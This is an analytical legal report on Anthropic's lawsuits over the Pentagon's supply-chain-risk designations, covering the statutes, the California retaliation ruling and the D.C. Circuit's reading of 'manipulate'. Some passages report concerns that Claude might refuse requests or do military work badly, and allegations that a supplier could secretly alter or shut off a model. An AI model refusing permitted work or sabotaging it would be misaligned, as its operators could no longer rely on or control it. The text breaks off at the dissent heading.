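Congress did not define "adversary". Endrias and Rozenshtein argue that, because the word appears alongside others such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", it must mean someone with hostile intent toward the supply chain. They add that Section 3252 gives a supplier fewer protections than FASCSA does, which would be strange if Congress had expected the Pentagon to use Section 3252 on American companies with a constitutional right to due process. Rozenshtein later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

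"Any person" in Section 4713 plainly includes an American company. The meaning of "otherwise manipulate" is less clear. The phrase could cover only covert, hostile acts like the others in the list, or any deliberate change to how a product behaves. Whether a supplier must intend harm depends largely on which reading is correct, and the D.C. Circuit decided that a supplier need not intend harm.

Under both definitions, someone must tamper with a product or system to spy on it, disrupt it or deny its use. Endrias and Rozenshtein accept that a supplier who can restrict a model during a military operation creates a "single point of failure". But they argue that "deny" describes the result of tampering, so a restriction the Pentagon knew about when it signed a contract would not meet either definition on its own.

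The two laws also differ greatly in how much technology they protect. Section 3252 covers only national security systems, which include those for intelligence, code-breaking, military command and weapons, but not routine business software such as payroll and personnel systems. Just Security notes that the military could keep using a designated company's product in its human resources offices, for example. Some of the administrative work done on GenAI.mil might also fall outside Section 3252.

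Section 4713 has no such exception. It extends to hardware and services with "embedded or incidental" information technology, which would include a networked photocopier.

Both laws also restrict the agency to acting in a "covered procurement". Broadly, this means a purchase in which the agency evaluates suppliers on supply-chain risk, or a contract that contains a clause about it. The agency may exclude a source that fails a supply-chain requirement or scores badly on supply-chain risk in an evaluation. It may also refuse to let a contractor subcontract to the source. Section 4713 adds the power to find that a source is not "responsible", which makes it ineligible for an award.

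### Findings, notice and urgent cases

Under either law, the secretary must conclude in writing that national security requires the exclusion and that he has no reasonable, less drastic way to reduce the supply-chain risk. He must also notify congressional committees and explain in the notice which less drastic measures he considered and why they were inadequate.

Section 4713 normally requires several more steps. The agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer must first jointly recommend action because of a "significant" risk. The agency then notifies the company and, as far as security allows, gives it the information behind the recommendation. The company has 30 days to answer. The agency head may decide only after this process and after consulting the chief information security officer, and must specify whether the decision covers one procurement or a class of them.

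An agency head may postpone some of these steps if an "urgent national security interest" requires immediate action, but only as far as the emergency requires. The agency head can decide before the company has received notice or replied, and then has 60 days to act on the decision. The agency head must send the notice and consider the company's reply as soon as practicable afterward, and tell Congress within seven days of any exclusion.

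Hegseth relied on this exception. Anthropic's *Petition for Review* (2026) quotes his notice, which was "effective immediately" and would last until he changed or ended it in writing. The notice applied to all of Anthropic's covered products and services, and under it the department would take every kind of action the law permits. Section 4713 allows a decision about a whole class of procurements, so this breadth was not automatically unlawful, but there was little sign of an attempt to fit the exclusion to a particular danger. The law requires a yearly review of such decisions.

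Section 3252 gives the supplier no right to advance notice, so it needs no emergency exception. Hegseth's letter under that law gave Anthropic 30 days to appeal to the department, but the exclusion had already taken effect.

### Why the cases went to two courts

Under FASCSA, a company must file any challenge directly with the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of notice (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). The judges review the agency's record instead of holding a trial.

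The law provides for review of "covered procurement actions", and a finding that a company is a risk may not count as one. In April 2026 the D.C. Circuit told both sides to address whether the Pentagon had taken any such action yet (*Order*, 2026). Anthropic answered that the designation notice had itself directed all the covered actions at once, and that the Pentagon had also canceled its 2025 agreement with the company.

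Section 3252 provides no special route to court, but a company can sue in a district court under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging agency decisions, and can also raise constitutional claims there. The Pentagon can make a challenge harder by withholding its reasons on national security grounds, because the statute then bars review "in a bid protest before the Government Accountability Office or in any Federal court".

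That bar is ambiguous. It might stop every lawsuit, or only bid protests, which are challenges to how an agency awards a contract. Endrias and Rozenshtein also think it might protect only the decision to withhold information, leaving the designation itself open to challenge. The question mattered less in Anthropic's case because the government put its whole administrative record on the public docket.

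### How an exclusion reaches other contractors

A secretary's finding does not automatically change what every Pentagon contractor may do. The department has to act through its contracts.

A designation under Section 3252 takes effect through the defense acquisition rules, which apply to contracts for national security systems. The rules cover technology that the Defense Department uses directly. They also cover technology that a contractor uses for certain purposes, if the contract requires it or the contractor needs it to a significant extent to do the work. They exclude equipment that a contractor acquires "incidental to a contract." A company that builds a missile-warning system can therefore face restrictions on the software in that system without having to replace the software that runs its own offices.

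FASCSA offers a separate route that is often confused with Section 4713. The 2018 act created the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency group that manages supply-chain risk across the government. After the Council's process, the secretary of homeland security can issue "FASCSA orders" for civilian agencies, the secretary of defense for the military, and the director of national intelligence for the intelligence agencies. If all three act, the exclusion covers the whole government. Endrias and Rozenshtein describe FASCSA as running through the Council, which is true of these orders, but an agency head using Section 4713 can act alone.

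Two standard clauses in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for government purchasing, apply FASCSA orders to contracts. Under FAR 52.204-29, a bidder declares, after a reasonable inquiry, that it will not supply or use anything that an applicable order prohibits. FAR 52.204-30 extends the prohibition through the life of the contract. The contractor must check the government's contractor database for new orders at least every three months, report prohibited products quickly and impose the same duties on its subcontractors.

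Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer suggested in November 2026 that the designation upheld by the D.C. Circuit may trigger these clauses. Contractors might then have to find out where they use Anthropic's products in government work, report that use, and stop it if the Pentagon tells them to.

The clauses make this doubtful. They define a FASCSA order by reference to the Council's regulations on exclusion and removal orders, while Hegseth acted under Section 4713. Congress dealt with the Council and the agencies' own powers in separate sections of the 2018 act. A month after Hegseth's Section 4713 letter, Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reported that the government had issued no exclusion order against Anthropic under FASCSA. On that reading, a contractor searching the database for a FASCSA order against Anthropic would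 have found none and would have had no duty to report.

The clauses could still matter indirectly. Section 4713 applies to contracts that include a clause on supply-chain risk, and FAR 52.204-30 is arguably such a clause. A contract containing it could therefore fall under Hegseth's authority even if the clause's own prohibition does not apply. The Pentagon could also seek a formal order later. Under the U.S. Code's *Functions and authorities*, the Council develops criteria for sharing information among agencies, including about decisions under Section 4713, so a designation by one agency could lead others to act.

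The Pentagon can also simply write the restriction into its contracts. In early March, its chief information officer told senior leaders to add limits on the use of Anthropic's products to all current and future contracts and to have contractors comply within 180 days. That term binds any contractor that accepts it, whether or not the FAR clauses apply.

### One contractor, three uses

The California court has struck down the Section 3252 designation. The Section 4713 designation was still in force in November 2026, with Anthropic's request for a rehearing pending, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. To compare what each would cover if valid, suppose a defense contractor uses Claude in three ways. It has built Claude into a classified intelligence tool for the Pentagon, its programmers use Claude to write code for a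 Pentagon contract, and its commercial division uses Claude to answer customers' questions.

Both statutes can apply to the classified tool, because an intelligence system is a national security system and Claude is part of what the contractor delivers. According to Wiley Connect, however, the Justice Department told the California court that the Section 3252 designation applied only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on the particular project. A contractor that obtained Claude through a cloud company might have no subcontract with Anthropic and could argue that the designation did not apply.

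Code that contractors write with Claude is the hardest case. The Justice Department conceded that Section 3252 did not stop a contractor with a general license for Claude from using it to write software, even for a national security system. The Pentagon could ask its contractors not to do this, but it would need an authority other than the Section 3252 designation.

Under Section 4713, the government took a broader position. It told the D.C. Circuit that contractors "may not use" Anthropic's products while working on Pentagon contracts, which would include writing code. The statute's wording supports this less clearly, since it allows the department to direct a contractor to exclude a source "from consideration for a subcontract", and a programmer's software subscription is not obviously a subcontract. When the D.C. Circuit described the ban in April, it mentioned only the use of Anthropic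 "as a subcontractor" on work for the department. A cautious contractor would probably stop using Claude for this work anyway, especially if its contract contained the Pentagon's new restriction.

Neither statute covers the service provided to ordinary customers. The D.C. Circuit noted that the department had not prohibited contractors from using Claude in work for anyone else, and the Justice Department accepted that Section 3252 has the same limit.

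In his post of February 27, Hegseth claimed to cover all three uses. He forbade anyone doing business with the military to "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", which would have stopped contractors from selling to the company as well as buying from it. Anthropic depends on computing from Amazon and Google, both major Pentagon contractors, so Endrias and Rozenshtein warned that the order could have cut the company off from its cloud infrastructure. The government later conceded in the California case that no statute authorized this part of the post.

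### Earlier bans and ordinary remedies

Congress has imposed something close to Hegseth's boycott before, but it passed a law to do so. Section 889 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019 bars agencies from buying equipment from Huawei, ZTE and some other Chinese companies. It also bars them from contracting with any company that uses the equipment as a substantial or essential part of a system, even in work unrelated to the government. A contractor could therefore lose federal work for having a Huawei switch at the core of its customer service network, but not for using Claude to answer calls on that network.

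The Kaspersky ban was narrower. The Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove the company's software in 2017, and Congress then banned the software across the federal government. Kaspersky and Huawei both argued in court that Congress had unconstitutionally punished them by name without a trial, and both lost.

In September 2025, the director of national intelligence issued the first publicly reported FASCSA order, against Acronis AG, a Swiss cybersecurity company with reported Russian ties. The order was limited to intelligence agencies' contracts. Acronis resembles the cases Congress discussed in 2018 much more closely than Anthropic does.

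An agency can suspend or debar a company it considers unfit to hold government contracts, for reasons such as fraud or serious failure to perform. Suspension is temporary, usually while an investigation or legal case continues. Debarment generally lasts no more than three years. Both apply across the executive branch, and the FAR permits them only to protect the government, "not for purposes of punishment".

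Debarment has a limited effect on subcontracting. A contractor generally may not give a debarred company a subcontract worth more than $45,000, unless it is for commercial products sold off the shelf. A standard Claude subscription might well qualify for this exception. So a full debarment, which requires more procedure than a Section 3252 designation, could still let the contractor's programmers use Claude.

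The mildest tool is termination for convenience, which lets an agency end a contract without showing that the supplier did anything wrong. The agency generally pays for completed work and reasonable closing costs, but not for the profits the supplier expected to make later. The supplier can still bid for other work.

This would have ended the Pentagon's direct agreement with Anthropic, but not every use of Claude by prime contractors. To address those uses, the department could have negotiated changes with the prime contractors one at a time, which would have been slower than a designation. The government argued that ordinary procurement powers did not deal adequately with Anthropic as a subcontractor. That is the best practical argument for using a supply-chain law, but it justifies using the law only if Anthropic posed the kind of risk the law describes.

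### Could the Pentagon have compelled Anthropic to supply Claude?

The Defense Production Act can force a company to supply the government, whereas all these measures remove a supplier. Hegseth threatened to use the act at the February meeting. Congress passed it in 1950, during the Korean War, and the military routinely uses it to get scarce parts on time.

The most relevant power, in Title I, lets the president require a company to accept an order needed for national defense and fill it before other customers' orders. Regulations call such an order a "rated order". Willful refusal is punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The act also protects companies from liability for damages when obeying an order makes them break other commitments.

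It is much less clear whether a rated order could remove Anthropic's two bans. The regulations let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regularly established terms of sale, or if the order is for a product or service the supplier does not provide. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms, since it had never offered any customer a model without a usage policy. The Pentagon could have replied that "terms of sale" means things like price and delivery, and that the act itself lets the president compel any company he finds capable of filling the order. Hegseth never used the power against Anthropic, so no court had to choose between these readings.

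Forcing the company to retrain Claude would have been a bigger step than ordering it to supply an existing model, because its engineers would have had to make something new. In 2020 President Trump used the act to direct the carmaker General Motors to make ventilators, which suggests that an order can go beyond a company's usual products. But General Motors was already working on ventilators with a specialist manufacturer, so the case did not test how far the government can go against a company that refuses.

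Anthropic could also have argued that training a model involves expressive choices that the First Amendment protects. The Pentagon could have pointed out that the company already trained special models for national security customers. A court might see a demand for another version as a request for an ordinary service, or as an order to build a product whose purpose Anthropic rejected.

The Pentagon's February 2026 demand did not require retraining Claude, because the two bans were only contract terms. If an order had removed those terms, the military could legally have tried both uses, but Claude might still have refused some requests or done the work badly.

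## Why did the federal court in California strike the measures down?

Anthropic's California case covered President Trump's order to federal agencies, Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with the company, and the designation under Section 3252. Judge Rita Lin blocked all three temporarily in March 2026 and permanently in August, mainly because she found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it. The case did not cover the designation under Section 4713.

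### The injunction of March 26

A preliminary injunction protects a plaintiff while a case continues. To get one, the plaintiff generally has to show that it will probably win the case and that without the injunction it would suffer harm that money could not repair later. Lin held a hearing on March 24, about two weeks after Anthropic sued, and ruled two days later.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) barred agencies from carrying out Trump's order and the Pentagon from enforcing Hegseth's post or the Section 3252 designation. The government had until April 6 to report how it was complying. Anthropic had to post a bond, which compensates a defendant if an injunction turns out to be wrong, but Lin set it at only $100. She delayed her order by seven days so the government could go to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals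 court for the western states. The government appealed on April 2 but never asked that court for an emergency stay.

Lin wrote in her opinion that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. She called it "Orwellian" to brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with the government, as quoted in WTOP News' *Trump administration appeals ruling that blocked Pentagon action against Anthropic* (2026). Michael called the decision a "disgrace" and said it contained dozens of factual errors and would disrupt Hegseth's ability to conduct operations with the partners he chose. The order, however, expressly let the Pentagon stop using Anthropic's products and switch suppliers, as long as it did so lawfully.

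Both sides then asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial that a judge can grant only if there is no genuine dispute about the facts that matter. By then the government had filed the full record behind its decisions. At a hearing on July 30, Lin said the record had in some ways "gotten worse for the government", according to MeriTalk's *Judge Questions Pentagon Evidence Behind Anthropic Supply-Chain Risk Designation*. On August 27 she issued a 59-page ruling.

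### Retaliation for speech

To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage a person of ordinary firmness from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same thing anyway, not merely that it could have.

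The government argued that the case involved no speech, only a company's refusal to accept a contract term. This is a serious argument because the First Amendment does not guarantee a company government contracts. But Amodei had publicly argued about the proper limits on military AI in his January essay, his interview with the *New York Times* and his statement of February 26. Lin held that the Constitution protects such speech even when the speaker is negotiating a contract on the same subject. She cited *Janus* (2018), in which the Supreme Court treated a public-sector union's bargaining over pay and benefits as speech on matters of great public concern. She also cited *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), in which the Court let the association pursue a claim that a New York regulator had tried to silence it by pressing insurers to drop it.

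The government did not dispute that its measures would discourage speech. More than 100 business customers had told Anthropic they feared being associated with it. Trade associations told the court that their members worried about the same treatment, and 38 people working in AI wrote that the measures would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks.

Lin judged the officials' motive mostly by what they had written. Hegseth accused Anthropic of arrogance, "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling". In his memorandum, Michael cited the company's public quarrel with the department as a reason to distrust the company. Trump and Hegseth had accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military. Lin took this to mean public pressure rather than just hard bargaining, because the private emails were respectful and Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon change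 suppliers. She also thought announcing the punishment on social media, before anyone had done the paperwork, made little sense except as a way to make an example of the company.

The ruling is most contestable on whether the government would have acted even if Anthropic had not spoken publicly. The government said it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. It noted that the company had campaigned for AI safety for years, but that the measures came only after the refusal. The timing gives this argument some support. Lin stressed that the measures came the day after Amodei's public statement, but they also came on the day of Hegseth's deadline.

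Lin answered that the Pentagon had accepted the same usage limits for two years while giving Anthropic a high-level clearance and praising its work. Nothing in the record mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute had reached the newspapers, and Hegseth made his threat after that. She also cited a government filing that said Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract allowed, which she read as a concession that signing the contract would not have spared Anthropic the designation. That inference is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's threat to designate Anthropic if it did not sign. But the government had the burden of proof, and its main explanation at the time, Michael's memorandum, repeatedly cited Anthropic's public statements.

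The government also argued that it would not have kept negotiating if it had wanted to punish speech. Lin thought Michael was trying to reach an agreement in private while Hegseth and Trump were punishing the company in public. She wrote that the Pentagon might well have signed a contract after making an example of the company, and that this supported the finding of retaliation.

### A contractor's right to criticize

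The government has more freedom to restrict the speech of its own employees than the speech of other citizens. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), which concerned a teacher fired for a letter criticizing the school board, the Supreme Court weighed the employee's interest in speaking against the government's interest in running its services. It extended this balancing test to independent contractors in 1996. The test would have helped the government by letting it argue that a loss of trust outweighed Anthropic's right to speak.

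Lin held that the *Pickering* test did not apply. The test gives the government latitude when it acts as an employer or a customer, for example by ending a contract. Here the government had permanently barred Anthropic from every agency and told private companies to stop dealing with Anthropic. She considered this a use of regulatory power, meant partly to warn other AI companies and contractors. The government's lawyer had conceded at the hearing that *Pickering* does not cover actions beyond keeping or ending contractual relationships.

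Lin applied the test anyway and reached the same result. The government argued that a complaint about a single contract was not a matter of public concern, but she found that Anthropic was discussing how far the government should be able to use frontier AI. She accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security. But the measures covered agencies with no national security role and business unrelated to the military, and the government offered no evidence that they needed to be so broad.

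The government's conduct also undercut its claim to fear sabotage. Hegseth had considered forcing Anthropic to supply Claude, and the day after the designation, Michael said an agreement was close. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, its new model with strong cybersecurity abilities. The government gave the court no evidence explaining why it would want such help from a company it considered an intolerable risk, though an administration might distrust a supplier in combat and still want its help with cyber defense.

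Lin also had to address *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump*, in which the Ninth Circuit had rejected a retaliation claim earlier in 2026. The appeals court found that the president would have issued the executive order in that case even without any hostility. The hostile remarks there were in a sheet of talking points that accompanied the order, whereas in Anthropic's case they were in the orders themselves.

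At the hearing, Lin asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. The government's lawyer would not answer yes or no. She thought this showed that the argument about trust could be used against almost any critic, since an agency can say it has lost trust in them.

### Notice and a chance to reply

The Fifth Amendment requires due process before the government takes away someone's liberty or property. Damage to reputation alone usually does not trigger this requirement, but under the "stigma-plus" doctrine it does when the government also takes away a legal right or benefit. The classic example is *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), which concerned a law that let officials publicly identify people as excessive drinkers and forbid anyone to sell them liquor.

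Lin found a closer parallel in *Hesai Technology v. Department of Defense*, which the D.C. Circuit had decided nine days earlier. The Pentagon had put Hesai on a public list of "Chinese military companies", which hurt its reputation and made it ineligible for some government contracts. The D.C. Circuit held that Hesai had a protected interest. Anthropic had likewise received a damaging label and lost its right to compete for federal work.

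The government replied that Anthropic could not have suffered much stigma because its revenue had grown in the spring. But this growth came after the March injunction, and Lin thought it was weak evidence of what would have happened without one.

She used the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much process Anthropic should have had. Under that test, a court weighs the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and the value of further safeguards, and the government's interest in its existing procedure. Here the risk of a mistake was high, because Anthropic could easily have corrected Michael's belief that it had access to deployed models, but had no chance to do so before the designation.

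In an emergency, the government can act first and hear objections later, for example when a suspected terrorist group might move its money abroad. Lin found no such urgency here. The government's remaining worry was that a future model might contain hidden flaws. But the Pentagon decides whether to install a new model, so it had time to hear from Anthropic first.

The government said that Anthropic could ask the department to reconsider or go to court, and that Section 3252 lets the Pentagon withhold information. Lin accepted that designations without advance notice will often be constitutional, because there is a real emergency or the target is a foreign entity without due process rights. But Anthropic was an American company with substantial federal business. Secrecy could not explain the lack of notice either, because the government had filed its entire record publicly.

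### The ban on contractors' other business

Most of the remaining claims came under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court set aside a final agency action that exceeds the agency's authority, skips required steps or lacks a reasoned basis.

Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity with Anthropic" was the easiest to decide, because the government conceded that no statute authorized it. The government argued instead that the ban was not a final action, because Hegseth had no power to issue such an order and so the court should assume he had not meant it.

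Lin pointed out that he had written "effective immediately" and called his decision final. Any company that did business with both the Pentagon and Anthropic before the March injunction would have been violating the order. The Pentagon could also have enforced it quietly, by denying offenders new contracts. Under the government's theory, an official's lack of authority to issue an order would have prevented courts from reviewing it. Although the government said the ban had no legal effect, its lawyers had refused in March to agree to an injunction against it.

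### Whether Anthropic was a supply-chain risk

Michael had argued that the "operational veto" he saw in Anthropic's contract terms met the definition in Section 3252. Lin disagreed. She read the statute as covering hacks and other covert acts by an adversary, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly.

The government made a better argument in court, saying that Anthropic's hostile public statements, and one executive's question about how the military had used Claude, raised the risk that the company would turn to sabotage if it did not get its way. It added that a judge should be especially reluctant to second-guess the Pentagon because predicting such risks is the Pentagon's expertise. A law about risk should not require the Pentagon to wait for a supplier to commit sabotage.

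Lin found no concrete reason to suspect Anthropic of planning sabotage, even though she gave the Pentagon the greatest possible deference and did not require proof. Many defense suppliers could try to hide something in an update, so that ability did not set Anthropic apart. Anthropic differed from the others because it had asked questions and explained its objections in public. If that were enough, she wrote, the statute would barely limit the secretary. She also thought the Pentagon could deal with any real risk by removing Claude under its ordinary procurement powers, with Anthropic's help.

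Lin did not address the America First Policy Institute's argument about the risks of depending on a supplier, but her reasoning suggests that dependence may be a good reason to change suppliers without meeting Section 3252's requirement of an adversary. In a November brief to the D.C. Circuit, the institute pointed to Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier models (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). This argument would have been weak in California, where the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models.

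Lin's view that Section 3252 requires a bad motive has held up so far. The D.C. Circuit later upheld the other designation without disputing that view, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

### The missing steps

Hegseth wrote, as Section 3252 requires, that no less intrusive measures were reasonably available, but the record contained no discussion of any. The six identical notices he then sent to congressional committees also left out the required discussion of alternatives.

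Michael had also written the risk assessment, although the Pentagon's regulations assign that job to the under secretary for intelligence. He said that his office had taken over AI risk assessments after reorganizations in 2025. But the Pentagon had not changed the regulations, and Michael did not say that the under secretary was unavailable.

The government conceded these errors but called them harmless, because Hegseth was committed to his decision and Congress had not asked for more information. A court can excuse such an error only if it clearly did not affect the procedure or the result. Lin was not convinced, because Hegseth might have changed his mind with fuller information and nobody could know what Congress would have done with a proper notice. The argument was also risky for the government, since insisting that nothing would have changed Hegseth's mind made it harder to show that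 he had decided on the evidence.

### A decision made before its reasons

The Pentagon also had to show that it had made a reasoned decision. Courts call an action "arbitrary and capricious" if, for example, an agency ignores an important part of the problem or gives an explanation that contradicts its evidence. They also reject invented reasons. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court sent back a decision to add a citizenship question to the census because the official explanation did not match the record.

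The government relied on *Biden v. Texas* (2022), in which the Supreme Court allowed an official to have a preference before the formal decision. But the agency in that case had spent six weeks reconsidering the question. Michael finished his memorandum one business day after Hegseth's post, and Hegseth signed the designation the next day. The only supporting document from before the post was a vendor's preliminary due diligence report, dated two days after Hegseth first threatened the designation. Lin found that the report contained no evidence of the risks the Pentagon claimed.

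The Pentagon's explanation changed during the lawsuit. In a March 17 declaration, Michael said it was reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. A week later, in a second declaration, he discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, the government said that access to a deployed model was not its "true concern". Lin thought a danger as serious as a shutdown in combat would have remained central to the case if the Pentagon had really believed in it.

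Lin also considered Michael's March 4 email saying that a contract was "very close". Judges normally review an agency's decision using only the agency's record, which did not include the email, but they can look further when there are signs of bad faith. She wrote that she would have reached the same conclusion without the email.

### What the government won

The government's main victory was on the separation of powers. Anthropic argued that neither the Constitution nor any statute lets a president order every agency to stop using one company's technology. It based this argument on *Youngstown* (1952), in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman's seizure of the steel mills.

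Lin rejected the claim. Under *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), a president who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. Anthropic had mentioned four procurement laws only as passing examples, and had not shown that the president clearly lacked any constitutional authority of his own to give such an order. The ruling therefore leaves open whether a president could tell agencies to drop a supplier for some other reason. Trump's order failed because it was retaliation and gave Anthropic no notice.

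Several agencies also won on some or all of the claims against them. Anthropic had sued them under a law that bars agencies from imposing sanctions without legal authority. The agencies said they were doing "internal IT housekeeping", but Lin ruled against the Pentagon and eight others that had ordered an end to their use of Anthropic's products. The Departments of Health and Human Services, Commerce and Veterans Affairs, NASA and the Securities and Exchange Commission won on this claim because the record did not show that they had gone beyond interim steps, but they still lost on free speech and due process. Anthropic had no evidence that the Social Security Administration, the Federal Reserve Board, the National Endowment for the Arts or the Executive Office of the President had taken part, and those four won on every claim.

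### The relief

Lin declared that the measures violated the First Amendment, the Due Process Clause and the Administrative Procedure Act, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. The National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) reports that she issued a separate order canceling the Section 3252 designation, Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, and nine agencies' orders. She also permanently barred the participating agencies from carrying out the measures, told them to withdraw their instructions to staff, and kept the power to enforce her order.

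The government asked Lin to send the designation back to the Pentagon for correction while leaving it in force, as the D.C. Circuit had done in *Hesai*. She refused because the Pentagon's errors in *Hesai* were only procedural, whereas Anthropic did not meet the definition of a risk. The government also argued that canceling the designation would be enough without an injunction, but that would not have dealt with Trump's order or stopped agencies from resuming it. She denied even a seven-day pause, because the government had complied with the March injunction for five months without identifying any harm.

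The Pentagon can still decline Anthropic's products or switch to another supplier by lawful means. It can also keep demanding "any lawful use" terms, since the ruling gives no supplier a right to sell on its own conditions. But its motive for ending a contract could still matter. Officials would face little legal risk from this judgment if they ended a contract because its terms did not suit the military, but a court could apply the *Pickering* test if they did so because of a newspaper interview.

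The judgment also gave little relief to contractors worried about the Section 4713 designation, which stayed in force. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer noted that the government "only had to win once" to create risks for everyone involved.

### The appeals

On April 22 the government asked the Ninth Circuit to pause its appeal of the March injunction until the D.C. Circuit ruled on the other designation, and the court agreed on April 27. Lin declined to pause her own case, as Law360's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War et al* (2026) noted, so she reached a final judgment before the D.C. Circuit ruled.

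The Ninth Circuit's order gives the government 21 days after the D.C. case is resolved to file a motion on what should happen next. The D.C. Circuit ruled on September 25, but Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, and the government opposed the request on November 18, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). The 21 days may therefore not have started. The Ninth Circuit probably has little left to decide in this appeal anyway, because a permanent injunction has replaced the temporary one.

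The government had 60 days, until October 26, to file a new appeal against the August judgment. It is unclear whether it did. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse described the Ninth Circuit case as ongoing in October and mentioned only the April appeal, but it last updated its account a week before the deadline. The judgment would ordinarily be final if the government did not appeal in time, and Lin's injunction would stay in force during any appeal unless a court suspended it.

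## Why did the appeals court in Washington uphold the other designation?

Anthropic challenged the Section 4713 designation directly in the D.C. Circuit (No. 26-1049). Three judges refused to suspend the designation in April 2026, and on September 25 they upheld it by two votes to one. The majority held that a supplier can be a supply-chain risk under this law without intending harm. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, whereas Lin had found four weeks earlier that officials were punishing the company for speaking publicly.

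### The refusal of a stay

On March 11 Anthropic asked the court to suspend the designation while the case continued. The test for granting such a request resembles the one for a preliminary injunction and includes how a suspension would affect the other side and the public. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Anthropic presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. It also pointed out that the Pentagon wanted it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding contractors to use it.

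Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to stay the designation on April 8, two weeks after Lin had blocked the other measures. They acknowledged that the case raised "novel and difficult questions" about what counts as a supply-chain risk and as an urgent security interest (NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*). But they thought the balance of harms favored the government. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war (Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*). They agreed to hear the case quickly.

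### The argument and the Pentagon's second decision

At the argument on May 19, Katsas said there was no doubt that Anthropic was a "good corporate citizen", but he questioned whether a company should decide what a commercial product can and cannot do, Courthouse News reported. He mentioned Anthropic's restrictions on election denial and misinformation.

Katsas also asked Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, why the company could not build its ban on lethal autonomous warfare into the model. Dunbar replied that this was not currently possible, because the model would need to detect whether a human was involved in the decision. If he was right, Anthropic could not train Claude to refuse only autonomous attacks. It could presumably train a model to refuse a wider range of targeting work, and the majority later relied on this kind of influence over a model's behavior.

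The Pentagon was still considering Anthropic's objections when the judges heard the case. It reaffirmed the designation on June 3, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*. Anthropic filed a second petition in case the June decision needed its own challenge, and the court combined it with the first. By September, the Pentagon had rejected Anthropic's reply to its accusations, which made it easier for the majority to excuse the lack of a hearing in March.

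### What "manipulate" means

Section 4713 lists sabotage, maliciously introducing an unwanted function, and extracting data, followed by "or otherwise manipulate". Anthropic argued that the whole list describes hostile acts.

Katsas, joined by Rao, disagreed. He read "manipulate" to mean arranging, operating or controlling something skillfully, and "deny", one of the harms the law names, to mean declining to allow something. On this reading, neither word requires a bad motive. He wrote that the law depends on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, had joined a brief supporting Anthropic.

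The argument applies to Claude because Anthropic trains the model to refuse certain tasks. Anthropic controls the product's design through this training, and each refusal denies the customer a function. Katsas therefore concluded that manipulation was a "certainty" and not just a risk, although he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

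The law's wording partly supports the majority. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, and a person can extract data without malice. The majority also compared the law with Section 3252, which refers to "an adversary" who may "subvert" a system. Those words suggest hostility more clearly than this law's "any person" and "manipulate", so the majority could accept Lin's view of Section 3252 as reasonable and still rule against Anthropic.

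But this reading covers a lot of ordinary software. The National Law Review suggests that a company able to cut off a customer who hasn't paid could "deny" access to its product, and that a company able to send updates could "manipulate" it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds a logistics contractor that refuses to send employees into a war zone without enough protection. This example is weaker, because the law concerns interference with information technology, not refusals of service in general.

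The law's other conditions limit this somewhat, because the Pentagon must also find that excluding a supplier is necessary for national security and that milder measures would not be enough. A cloud company's standard clause on unpaid bills would not by itself justify either finding. How much these conditions protect suppliers depends on how closely judges examine the findings, and the majority deferred considerably to the Pentagon.

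### Judge Henderson's dissent

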